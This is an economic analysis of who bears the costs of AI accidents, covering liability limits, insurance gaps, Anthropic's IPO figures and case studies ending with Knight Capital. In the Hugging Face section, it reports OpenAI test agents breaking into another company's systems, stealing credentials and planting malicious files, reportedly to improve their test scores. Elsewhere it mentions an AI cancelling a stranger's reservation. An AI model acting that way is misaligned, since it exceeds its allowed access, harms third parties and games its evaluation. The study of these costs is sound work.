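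Anthropic's accounts show how far market value and available cash can differ. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the $83 price set for its November stock-market debut, which would cover 22% of a $5 trillion harm. The shares opened at $111.50, so by this measure the most the company could lose rose by about a third overnight, though it had no more money to pay victims.

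Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal also mentions a private placement of another $26 billion. These total about $237 billion, before any spending since September. That would cover an $80 billion harm but less than 5% of a $5 trillion one.

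Victims might also have to share a failed company's assets with its other creditors. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If it failed, its suppliers would probably claim damages for broken contracts alongside the accident's victims. Secured lenders are usually paid before both groups, so a company can reduce the most it could have to pay victims by pledging its assets to lenders, or by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns little.

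A promise to pay more does not raise the most a principal can lose. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without a stated limit. These indemnities can shift more of a moderate loss to Anthropic, but in a large enough disaster Anthropic can pay only what it has.

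The most a party can lose also differs greatly along the supply chain. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage to a stranger's factory. If only the user is liable and has $50,000, the user can pay 0.5% of the damage. A small company that deployed the agent and has $2 million can pay 20%, and the developer, worth $800 billion, can pay all of it. How much the victim can recover therefore depends on whom the law holds liable.

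### Owners and directors

A company's shareholders have a lower limit on their losses than the company does. Under company law's rule of limited liability, they can lose the value of their shares, but victims normally cannot claim their other property. Someone who owns $10,000 of shares in the $800 billion developer loses about $1,000 if the company pays for an $80 billion harm. The same person loses all $10,000 if a $5 trillion harm bankrupts the company, and would lose no more if the harm were ten times as large.

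The people who control a company may own only a small part of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a special share that belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, but no right to Anthropic's profits or assets. The co-founders also hold ordinary shares, so they would lose money if Anthropic collapsed, but the special share would give them the same control even if they held far fewer ordinary shares.

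Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the power to elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic says the trustees are "financially disinterested", and the trust's shares carry no economic rights. This is meant to let the trustees weigh interests other than profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty may change the decisions directors make, but it doesn't increase what they would personally lose from a bad one.

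Executives can lose their jobs and savings, and they can go to prison if they committed a crime. Companies usually buy directors-and-officers insurance to protect executives from personal liability, so an executive's loss can be well below what they own.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can increase how much victims collect, but it does not increase the most the company itself can lose. Suppose the $800 billion developer has a policy that pays up to $5 billion. After an $80 billion accident, the developer loses $75 billion and the insurer loses $5 billion. This creates a $5 billion gap between the developer's loss and society's, which would be equal without insurance. After a $5 trillion accident, the victims collect $805 billion instead of $800 billion. The developer still loses $800 billion, and the gap is still $4.2 trillion, because the insurer's $5 billion is part of society's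 loss but not the developer's.

The policies on sale for AI risks in late 2026 would cover only a small fraction of an $80 billion harm. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. It would take 1,600 such policies to cover the whole harm. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

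Insurers that specialise in AI risks estimate that the largest AI companies could face liabilities of tens and possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, relaying a Financial Times report, puts OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at only about $300 million. Even the lowest estimate is many times that amount. The specialist insurers have some interest in a high estimate because they sell the cover, but OpenAI's insurance would fall short even if the liabilities were several times smaller than they estimate.

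The limits are small partly because AI failures may not happen independently. An insurer can pay the few customers who have accidents out of the premiums of the many who don't. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who notes that many organisations depend on the same models and providers, so one fault could bring claims from all of them at once. Eling thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but he considers failures across many organisations and extreme scenarios with little historical data much harder to insure.

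Many businesses that use AI rely on general liability insurance, which covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Most existing policies don't mention AI, so after an accident the business and its insurer may disagree about whether the policy covers it. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now cover falls under such "silent" policies.

Insurers have begun to remove coverage for AI-related losses from their policies. By the middle of 2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state commissioners approved more than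 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering others for AI agents.

These are counts of permissions to exclude AI, not of policies that exclude it. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and says that older exclusions, for example for cyber incidents or professional services, should worry policyholders more. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can use Verisk's forms, but AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and will recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer does so. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but it may be large enough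 to slow the change.

The wording of an exclusion matters as much as whether a policy has one. An exclusion for claims "for" AI-generated output may leave a business covered when AI played only a small part in an accident, while one for claims "arising out of" such output may not. Some policies written for AI cover only a model that the customer declared in advance, used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* notes, so they may not pay when an AI system hurts someone.

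CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. The largest AI developers are an exception because they can use investors' money instead. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considered setting aside part of about $60 billion in investor funds for lawsuits. Anthropic used its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Sellers says its insurance did not fully cover. The case concerned copying rather than an accident, and the settlement was about 0.14% of Anthropic's value at its offer price. The largest developers can absorb losses of that size without insurers, so the lack of cover matters mainly for much larger losses.

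Anthropic warns in its registration statement, filed on 26 October 2026, that its existing insurance may be insufficient, in a passage that National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes at length. It adds that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the exposure from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic may also be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, which could leave it with large uninsured losses.

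This warning is weaker evidence than it sounds. The finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies about to sell shares commonly list every risk they can think of. Anthropic says only that capacity "may" fall short, and the quoted passages give no estimate of the harm or the industry's capacity. The warning is also about Anthropic's own exposure, since it is meant to tell investors what they could lose. Still, it is consistent with what insurers say about the cover they can offer.

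### Losses larger than the harm

A company can lose more than the harm it caused, as long as the loss stays below its ceiling. Customers may expect more accidents and leave, even if the company has already compensated every victim. Regulators may restrict all its products because one of them failed. A highly valued company can lose a lot in this way. If an accident reduced Anthropic's value at the offer price by 8%, its shareholders would lose $88 billion, more than the $80 billion harm in the earlier example.

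Suppose the $800 billion developer does $80 billion of harm and compensates the victims in full. It also spends $2 billion on repairs, pays an $8 billion fine and loses $30 billion in profit, of which rivals gain $20 billion. The developer loses 80 + 2 + 8 + 30 = $120 billion. The total social cost is 80 + 2 + 10 = $92 billion, because the fine and the rivals' gain are transfers. The gap is −$28 billion, so if the developer expects all this, it has more reason to prevent the accident than society does.

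If these extra costs stay the same as the harm grows, the gap stays at −$28 billion until the harm reaches $760 billion and the developer runs out of money. The gap then rises by a dollar for each additional dollar of harm. It becomes positive when the harm exceeds $788 billion, and reaches $4.212 trillion when the harm is $5 trillion. Reputation and fines can therefore more than close the gap for accidents that the developer can survive, but they hardly affect it for the largest ones, where the developer already expects to lose everything and has no reputation left to protect.

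Even for a smaller accident, the extra costs may never arise. Customers will leave only if they learn of the accident, believe the company was at fault and have another supplier to turn to. They may also care less if the accident hurt strangers than if it hurt them. A company that keeps most of its customers and avoids most lawsuits can lose much less than the harm it did, even when its loss is far below the ceiling.

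An accident can also hurt other companies through reputation and regulation. If it persuades customers that all AI agents are unsafe, the developer's rivals lose business too. A new law may impose costs on every developer, including those with a good safety record. The company that caused the accident bears only part of these losses, so they can widen the gap between its loss and society's even when its own loss is large.

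### When the decision-makers die

In the most severe accidents, the principal's largest loss may be life rather than money. If an accident kills the people who decided to run the system, each of them loses their life and everything they own, which is the most a person can lose.

A developer's liability grows with the harm until it reaches the company's assets, but it falls to zero if the accident kills everyone, because nobody is left to sue, collect a fine or pay an insurance claim. Bloomberg Law accepts that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilisational scale. Investors cannot protect themselves either, and thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its technology killed everyone.

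If an AI accident killed everyone, the decision-maker's own death would be one among more than eight billion. Even if the principal included all of Anthropic's employees, who numbered about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, their deaths would be only about one in every 1.5 million.

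## Which costs fall on everyone else?

Few accidents kill the people who decided to run the system. Far more often, the losses spread to the victims' customers, taxpayers, rival developers and sometimes people not yet born. An estimate of the gap between the principal's losses and society's must include all of these groups without counting any loss twice.

The estimate should also leave out costs that would have arisen without an accident. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reviews the costs that AI shifts onto others, from higher electricity bills near data centres to lost jobs and catastrophic risk. Households in Ohio's data-centre corridor pay more for electricity even when every AI system works as its developer intended. Such costs belong in a judgement of AI as a whole, not in an estimate of what accidents cost.

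| Who bears the cost | Real losses | Transfers | What overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct victims | Injuries, destroyed property, repair work | Compensation, insurance payments | The damage and the payment for it |
| Their customers and suppliers | Output that nobody replaces | Profits that move to a competitor | Lost sales at successive stages of a supply chain |
| Firms that use the same model | Work that stops because no substitute exists | Refunds from the model's provider | The firms' losses and the refunds |
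| Taxpayers | Staff time and equipment for the response | Aid to victims | Public borrowing and the taxes that repay it |
| Bystanders | Time and materials for precautions | The security supplier's extra profit | A precaution and the harm it prevents |
| Other developers | Useful products that arrive late or never | Profits that move to other industries | A fall in share prices and the lost profits behind it |
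| People not yet born | Lasting loss of life, knowledge or nature | Taxes that repay lenders | The original damage and later payments for it |

### Victims and the people who depend on them

The National Law Review's *Rogue AI* mentions an AI system that cancelled another person's reservation to help its user jump a waitlist. If the place was worth 40 to each of them, the user gained 40 and the stranger lost 40, so the total social cost is zero, apart from the stranger's trouble in making new plans. The gap between the social cost and the cost to the principal, here the user, is 40, because the principal's cost is −40. The gap can therefore be large even when an accident destroys almost nothing.

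Losses further along the supply chain are harder to add up. Suppose a haulage company's AI agent mistakenly switches off the cooling in another firm's warehouse, spoiling food worth 100. A café that depends on the warehouse closes for a week and loses 20 in sales. From that 20, it would have paid its staff 8 and a vegetable farm 6, leaving 6 for the owner.

The farm sells its vegetables elsewhere for 4, so it loses 2. The staff lose 8 in pay but get a free week that they value at 3, so they lose 5. The owner loses 6. A rival café makes 4 more in profit, and the diners who go there like it slightly less, so they lose 1. The café's closure adds 2 + 5 + 6 + 1 − 4 = 10 to the 100 lost in spoiled food.

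Adding the café's lost sales of 20 to the farm's lost sale of 6 counts the vegetables twice, because the price of a meal already includes them. The total of 26 also ignores everything people did to make up for the closure. Similarly, if the haulage company pays the warehouse a settlement of 100 for spoiled food worth 100, adding the two gives 200, which counts the same loss twice.

The warehouse has a good chance of recovering its loss in court. The café's chances are worse, because courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages to people who suffered only financial loss and no damage to their own property. A haulage company may therefore pay the warehouse in full but never pay for the café's closure.

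### When many firms use the same model

One fault in a widely used model can affect many firms at once, which is part of why AI is hard to insure. Widespread failures can also start outside the model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of a firm whose AI coding agent, supplied by another company, introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns.

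Simultaneous failures can cost more than the same number of separate ones, because customers have nowhere else to go. Suppose every café in town relies on one AI ordering system, and it fails everywhere for a week. No rival café earns the extra 4, and diners who would have lost 1 by going elsewhere lose 5 instead. The loss per café rises from 2 + 5 + 6 + 1 − 4 = 10 to 2 + 5 + 6 + 5 = 18. A hundred simultaneous closures would cost 1,800, compared with 1,000 if they were spread over different towns and weeks. Multiplying the cost of one typical failure by the number of firms would therefore underestimate the cost of a simultaneous failure.

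Each café owner chose to use the ordering system, so the owner's loss of 6 is external if the developer counts as the principal but not if the owner does.

IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial that includes a category called AI-dependency losses. In these cases, something other than AI causes the initial disruption, but the business takes longer to recover because it relies on AI and has no adequate fallback. A flood that closes a data centre is not an AI accident, for example, but some of the resulting loss comes from the decision to depend on AI, and that part could reasonably count as a cost of AI adoption.

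### Public money and bystanders' precautions

Governments spend money investigating accidents, helping victims and taking companies to court. The investigators' time is a real cost, even if they are already on the payroll, because they could have worked on something else. Aid to victims is a transfer from taxpayers. If the government fines the company enough to recover what it spent, the company bears the cost instead of taxpayers, and adding the fine to the spending would count the investigation twice.

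Businesses not involved in an accident may also spend money because of it. *Rogue AI* advises companies to check whether their insurance covers AI systems that act on their own, to settle by contract who pays when one does harm, and to document their safeguards. These steps take managers' and lawyers' time. The advice comes from a legal publication, whose readers include lawyers who are paid for such work.

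Whether such precautions count as a cost of the accident depends on whether the accident created the danger or only revealed it. Suppose a firm spends 5 on security checks after an accident at another company. If the accident leaked passwords that would have cost the firm 8 on average without the checks, and the checks remove that danger completely, the firm has lost 5. The 8 should not be added, because the checks prevented that loss. If the same danger had already existed unnoticed, the firm is 3 better off than it would have been without the accident.

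### What others learn from an accident

Other companies can benefit from an accident at one company by learning about a weakness it exposed. If a hundred firms each gain 3 from this, their combined gain of 300 reduces the total social cost, and could even bring it below the principal's own cost. But the gain includes only what people would not have learned otherwise. If a deliberate test would have exposed the same weakness a month later, the only benefit is learning about it a month sooner. Criminals may also learn from a published account of how an AI system broke into a network, which reduces the benefit or reverses it.

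The company that had the accident receives little of this benefit. It pays for the investigation, and publishing the results may embarrass it or help people who are suing it. *Rogue AI* advises firms to treat their safety records as the litigation exhibits they will become. A company that follows this advice may document its safeguards more carefully, but it has good reason to share as little as possible about a failure. The public then bears the harm without learning everything it could from the accident.

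Some apparent gains from an accident are mostly payments for work. If victims pay a security consultant 50 for a week of repairs, and the consultant would otherwise have earned 45 from another client, the consultant gains 5. The other client goes without that help, so the repairs use up about 45 worth of labour.

### Restrictions and lost trust

An AI accident could harm other developers' business by more than the direct damage it does. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that an AI catastrophe could do around $100 billion of direct damage. AIUC estimates that the wider economic losses would be in the trillions of dollars if insurers withdrew cover, businesses became less keen on AI and investors moved their money elsewhere.

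AIUC works in AI insurance, so it has an interest in a large figure. The larger estimate may also count many transfers as costs. If investors move $1 trillion from AI companies that would have returned 8% a year to other companies that return 6%, the economy loses about $20 billion a year, not the $1 trillion, which is still invested. Whether the fallout would cost trillions depends on how much better the abandoned AI projects were than what replaced them, which a fall in AI share prices would not measure.

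Customers can gain or lose when an accident reduces their trust. If they had thought a dangerous product was safe, they are better off avoiding it. But if an accident at one developer puts them off another developer's safe product, they give up its benefits for no reason. Restrictions imposed after an accident can also help or harm society. A rule that blocks useful, harmless products is a loss, but one that prevents more harm than it causes is a benefit, and it may exist only because of the accident.

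It is hard to know how much distrust any accident causes. *Rogue AI* cites a Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 67% expected AI to have consequences that people ultimately could not control. Without earlier polls that asked the same questions, nobody can tell how much of this distrust existed before that summer's accidents.

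Insurers' reluctance is also hard to attribute to particular incidents. CSIS cites a 2025 report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, which tested generative AI against nine criteria that insurers use to judge whether they can cover a new risk. Generative AI failed three and strained five more. Those difficulties existed before the incidents of summer 2026, so no one incident accounts for the whole cost of missing insurance.

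### People not yet born

Some losses outlast everyone alive at the time. If an accident destroys the only copy of an archive or wipes out a species, every later generation goes without it. If it kills young adults, the children they would have had are never born, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. For the largest catastrophes, most of the estimated loss can depend on whether those unborn children are counted.

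Future people cannot sue or bargain with a developer, so the developer does not bear their losses unless a present-day government or court acts on their behalf.

Future people can be taxed for an accident without losing as a group. Suppose a government borrows 50 to clean up after an accident and repays it from taxes over thirty years. The clean-up uses workers and machines now, and the later taxes go to the lenders or their heirs, who are also future people. Adding the taxes to the 50 would therefore count the clean-up twice. Future people do lose as a group if the borrowing took money away from roads, schools or research that would have benefited them.

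### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, so it was clearly the principal. Hugging Face was a third party that had not delegated any task to the agents.

The intrusion was large by some measures. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) reports about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports allegations that roughly 700 agents took part, and that they stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. These numbers don't measure damage, because a single deleted database can ruin a company that thousands of failed login attempts may cost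 almost nothing.

Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done and repair its systems, but the cost of that work has not become public. The best-known figure in the case, $100 million, is what Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for. Constantin (2026) explains in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that Delangue wanted computing power instead of cash, so that Hugging Face's community could build defences against such attacks. He also asked OpenAI to release the full record of what the agents did. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

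The $100 million is a demand, and it could be far above or below what the intrusion cost. If all of Hugging Face's employees, about 200 people, had spent a month on the intrusion at an assumed $20,000 each, their time would have cost $4 million. Outside experts and lost business could raise that considerably, but Delangue did not present the $100 million as the sum of such costs. If OpenAI provided the computing power, it would be a transfer, and it might cost OpenAI less than $100 million if some of its computers would otherwise have stood idle.

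The Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) summarises a CNN interview in which Delangue spoke of good talks with OpenAI and said that Hugging Face had neither the resources nor the desire for long court battles with the largest AI developers. The absence of a claim for damages therefore doesn't show that Hugging Face lost little. A small victim may bear its own costs because recovering them would be too expensive.

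On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, and seeks no damages. LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law and another state law that prevents a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

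LASST says the hack forced it to divert staff and money, which would be an external cost. It had a motive to assert this cost because it uses it to claim standing (the right to bring the case). It seeks no damages, so it had little need to put a figure on the cost. Responding to AI accidents may also be part of such a group's normal work.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, reports that Bonta compared OpenAI's conduct to a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and to impose penalties for money it made from the high-risk parts of its business. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over problems that other large AI developers share. Farrell mentions no settlement between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

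Penalties of that kind would depend on what OpenAI earned rather than what its victims lost, and they would normally go to the state. Suppose the intrusion cost Hugging Face 10 and OpenAI 20, and OpenAI then paid a penalty of 30. OpenAI would lose 50, the state would gain 30, and the total social cost would be 30, ignoring legal costs. The gap between the social cost and OpenAI's cost would be −20, but Hugging Face would still be 10 worse off, so a negative gap does not mean the victim has been compensated.

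OpenAI's own costs began well before any judgment. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. If its computers and staff moved to other useful work in the meantime, the pause cost OpenAI only the difference in value between that work and the training. Customers may have had to wait longer for a new model, and competitors may have gained from the delay.

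In the ledger below, "measured" would mean someone had published a counted amount. "Claimed" means an interested party asserts the cost, and "unknown" means nobody has given an amount or shown that the cost arose.

| Party | Cost or gain | Real loss or transfer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week training pause | Real, as far as resources stood idle | Length claimed, cost unknown |
| OpenAI | Security work | Real | Claimed, without an amount |
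| OpenAI | Legal defence | Real | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Penalties that California seeks | Transfer to the state | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | Investigation and repair | Real | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | Lost customers | Partly a transfer to competitors | Unknown |
| Hugging Face's users | Checks on their own accounts and files | Real | Unknown |
| LASST | Diverted staff and money | Real | Claimed, without an amount |
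| California and its courts | Staff time | Real | Unknown |
| Other AI developers | Internal reviews, lost trust | Partly real | Unknown |
| Other firms | New precautions | Real, unless they prevent greater losses | Unknown |
| Everyone who learns from the intrusion | Fewer later accidents | Gain | Unknown |

No entry in the ledger has a measured amount, so there is no basis for saying whether OpenAI or everyone else lost more. OpenAI may well have lost more than Hugging Face, because it delayed work on very valuable products and faces two lawsuits. According to LASST's complaint, the agents were looking for data that would improve their test scores, so they gained nothing that belongs in the ledger.

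There is some evidence that accidents impose costs on other developers. After OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own systems and published the results, and Delangue named Anthropic as another company with such problems. The review took staff time, but finding those problems may have spared Anthropic and people outside the company greater losses.

The ledger leaves out other intrusions by OpenAI's agents. LASST's complaint also lists an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and attacks on Australian government websites. These firms and public bodies had their own costs, which belong in separate ledgers. OpenAI's security work probably helps prevent repeats of all these incidents, so charging its full cost to each would count it several times.

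### What incident collections show

Most collections of AI incidents record events instead of losses, which limits how well they can fill in what one case leaves unknown. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) covers a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), and many of the lawsuits are copyright disputes. Businesses that merely deploy AI barely appear in the data so far. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that misinformation dominates the incidents and intellectual property dominates the lawsuits. The two accounts may draw on the same data, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

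The people harmed in recorded AI incidents are often third parties. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) presents an analysis of 346 incidents that the public AI Incident Database recorded in 2025. Of these, 179 involved fake voices, videos or images of people. The victims included politicians, business leaders and private individuals. A woman in Florida reportedly lost $15,000 to criminals who imitated her daughter's voice, and a British widow lost about £500,000 to fraudsters posing as an actor.

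Few of these deepfake cases are accidents in the sense used so far, because the fraudster is the principal and the AI system did what the fraudster wanted. The stolen money is a transfer if one counts the thief's gain, though many people would object to counting it. The real losses include the victims' distress, the time police and banks spend on the cases, and the effort everyone else now puts into checking who is calling. More than half of the 346 incidents involved deepfakes, so the total is a poor measure of how often AI systems do harm that nobody intended.

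An estimate of external costs based on US federal court opinions would miss many of the people whom AI failures affect. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares these opinions with recorded incidents. About 26% of the incidents (261) concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which is the category closest to accidents, and this category had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15% of incidents, while similar subjects made up less than 5% of opinions.

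Copyright holders are easier to find in court because they often have lawyers, documents and a recognised legal claim. Someone wrongly refused a loan may not even know that an AI system made the decision. Many cases also settle or end before a judge writes an opinion, so even harms that reach a court can be missing from a collection of opinions.

Recorded AI incidents are rising quickly. Allianz cites figures from the MIT AI Risk Initiative of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, or growth of about 59% a year. That is near the top of the range the insurance economist Eling found across four databases of AI incidents and litigation, which Homeland Security News Wire reports as 29.7% to 62.2% a year. Eling warns that the growth partly reflects reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover, and he cautions against reading the figures as actuarial estimates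 of losses.

Growing use could account for all of the increase. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that lawsuits over frontier AI have roughly tripled since 2023, while business spending on access to leading AI models has grown 25-fold, so lawsuits per dollar have fallen to about 12% of their 2023 level. Recorded incidents per dollar have fallen similarly. A rising count is therefore poor evidence that each use is becoming more dangerous. The falling rate does not prove that AI has become safer, though, because lawsuits often follow harm by years and spending can grow faster than the number of risky tasks.

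Eling also reports, from an OECD database, that the rate of physical harm is more than twice as high for AI systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. Unsupervised systems may do different work, such as driving, in which any failure is more likely to injure someone, so the difference doesn't show that supervision halves the harm.

Sources disagree in particular about the losses of companies that deploy AI. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, covered in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), concludes that deployers of other companies' AI tools carry most of the risk. That seems to conflict with the study of 713 incidents, in which deployers barely appear. Both can be right if deployers have gaps in their insurance but have not yet had many large losses. The insurer Testudo helped produce the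 Gallagher Re report and had an interest in drawing attention to those gaps.

*RealHarm* (2025) collects failures by language-model applications. Reputational damage was the main harm to the deploying organisation in almost 90% of these cases, and financial loss in only two. Collections that rely on public reports will tend to show this pattern whatever deployers actually lost, because an incident that reaches the newspapers almost always embarrasses someone, while a company that quietly pays for an AI system's mistake may never appear in the data.

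Costs also stay hidden because, according to Allianz, insurers may record a loss involving AI as a cyber claim, a product liability claim or a crime, and it can be difficult to tell whether AI played a part. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* concludes that every report on AI harm is "a floor rather than a measurement", because no system yet tracks such harm. That is probably true of the number of harmful events, but it is less certain for money, because a collection of reports can list unproven allegations, record the same event twice or include sums that victims demanded but never lost. Even a perfect count of events would give a $15,000 fraud the same weight as a failure that stopped thousands of businesses.

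## What do accidents with counted costs show?

Nobody has published a measured cost for the Hugging Face intrusion. Four older accidents in automated systems have better cost records, because regulators, courts or insurers needed figures. In 2012 a trading firm's software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake. In 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman who was lying under it. In 2024 a faulty security update crashed computers around the world. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated calculation to demand money it had no legal right to claim.

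Only the robotaxi used machine learning to decide what to do. The trading software followed fixed rules, the update was an ordinary software fault, and the Australian calculation was little more than division. The four cases are still useful for studying the gap between the principal's loss and society's, because who bears a loss depends on who traded with the principal, who relied on it and what the law made it pay, not on whether the software learned from data. The cases are a poor guide to how often or how badly AI agents will fail. They also over-represent well-documented losses, such as those of listed companies.

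### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital traded shares for itself and for other brokers' customers, and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order-routing software flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US securities regulator's order penalising the firm, gives the fullest account.

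Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that this code used to detect when an order was complete, and never tested the code again. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the old function's switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old code, which could no longer detect that an order was complete and kept sending smaller orders. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, where it had been working correctly, and those servers began to run the old code too.

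The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades, totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Almost all of that money went to other traders. If Knight paid $10.40 for a share worth $10, the seller received the extra 40 cents. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) explains that Knight's system should have been buying from and selling to itself, which would have cost it little, but other firms' computers noticed the orders and joined in. The SEC found that some market participants got better prices than they would have without Knight's orders, and others got worse ones. A pension fund buying the same shares that morning also overpaid, but its loss was a gain to whoever sold to it,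 so the other traders as a group still gained about what Knight lost.

Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, measured how far Knight's orders moved the market. Shares that Knight bought heavily rose by about 4%, those it sold heavily fell by about as much, and prices took a day to return to normal. A 4% move on positions of $6.65 billion is about $266 million, so Knight probably lost a good part of the $460 million in other ways. It may have paid the difference between dealers' buying and selling prices many times over, or accepted a discount to get rid of the shares quickly. Those payments would also have gone to other traders.

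Knight put its trading losses and the related legal and professional costs at $468.1 million, of which at most about $8 million went to lawyers and advisers. Raising the $400 million of new capital it needed to survive cost another $40.5 million in fees and expenses. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU Law's database of such cases. The total is about $521 million, of which at least $472 million went to other traders and the government. The remaining $49 million or so is less than a tenth of the total, and some of it was profit for the bankers and lawyers who received it.

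These amounts are before tax. Knight could deduct its loss from taxable profits, but the traders who gained owed tax on their gains, so the government's tax revenue may not have changed much.

Some of Knight's other reported losses overlap with the $521 million or with each other. The Associated Press's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) reports that the investors who rescued the firm received stock convertible into a 73% stake. If the stake was worth more than they paid for it, the old shareholders lost the difference and the rescuers gained it. Knight also wrote down its goodwill and other intangible assets by $143 million, an accounting estimate of lost future profits. Knight certainly lost profits. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reports that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, fell by 44% in August.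 Other firms presumably handled much of the lost volume.

The least certain figure is the harm to the market as a whole. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that large institutions paid more to trade the affected shares for over a week, but their abstract gives no total in dollars. Part of the extra cost was income for the dealers who charged it. The loss to society consists of things like sales that investors called off because trading had become too expensive. That loss would have to exceed about $470 million for the social cost to be larger than Knight's own loss, which seems a lot for a disturbance of that length in 154 stocks. The social cost was therefore probably much smaller than Knight's loss.

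This result depends on the rescue. If Knight had failed before paying for the shares it bought, the sellers or the institutions that guaranteed the trades would have borne part of the loss.

### Cruise, 2023

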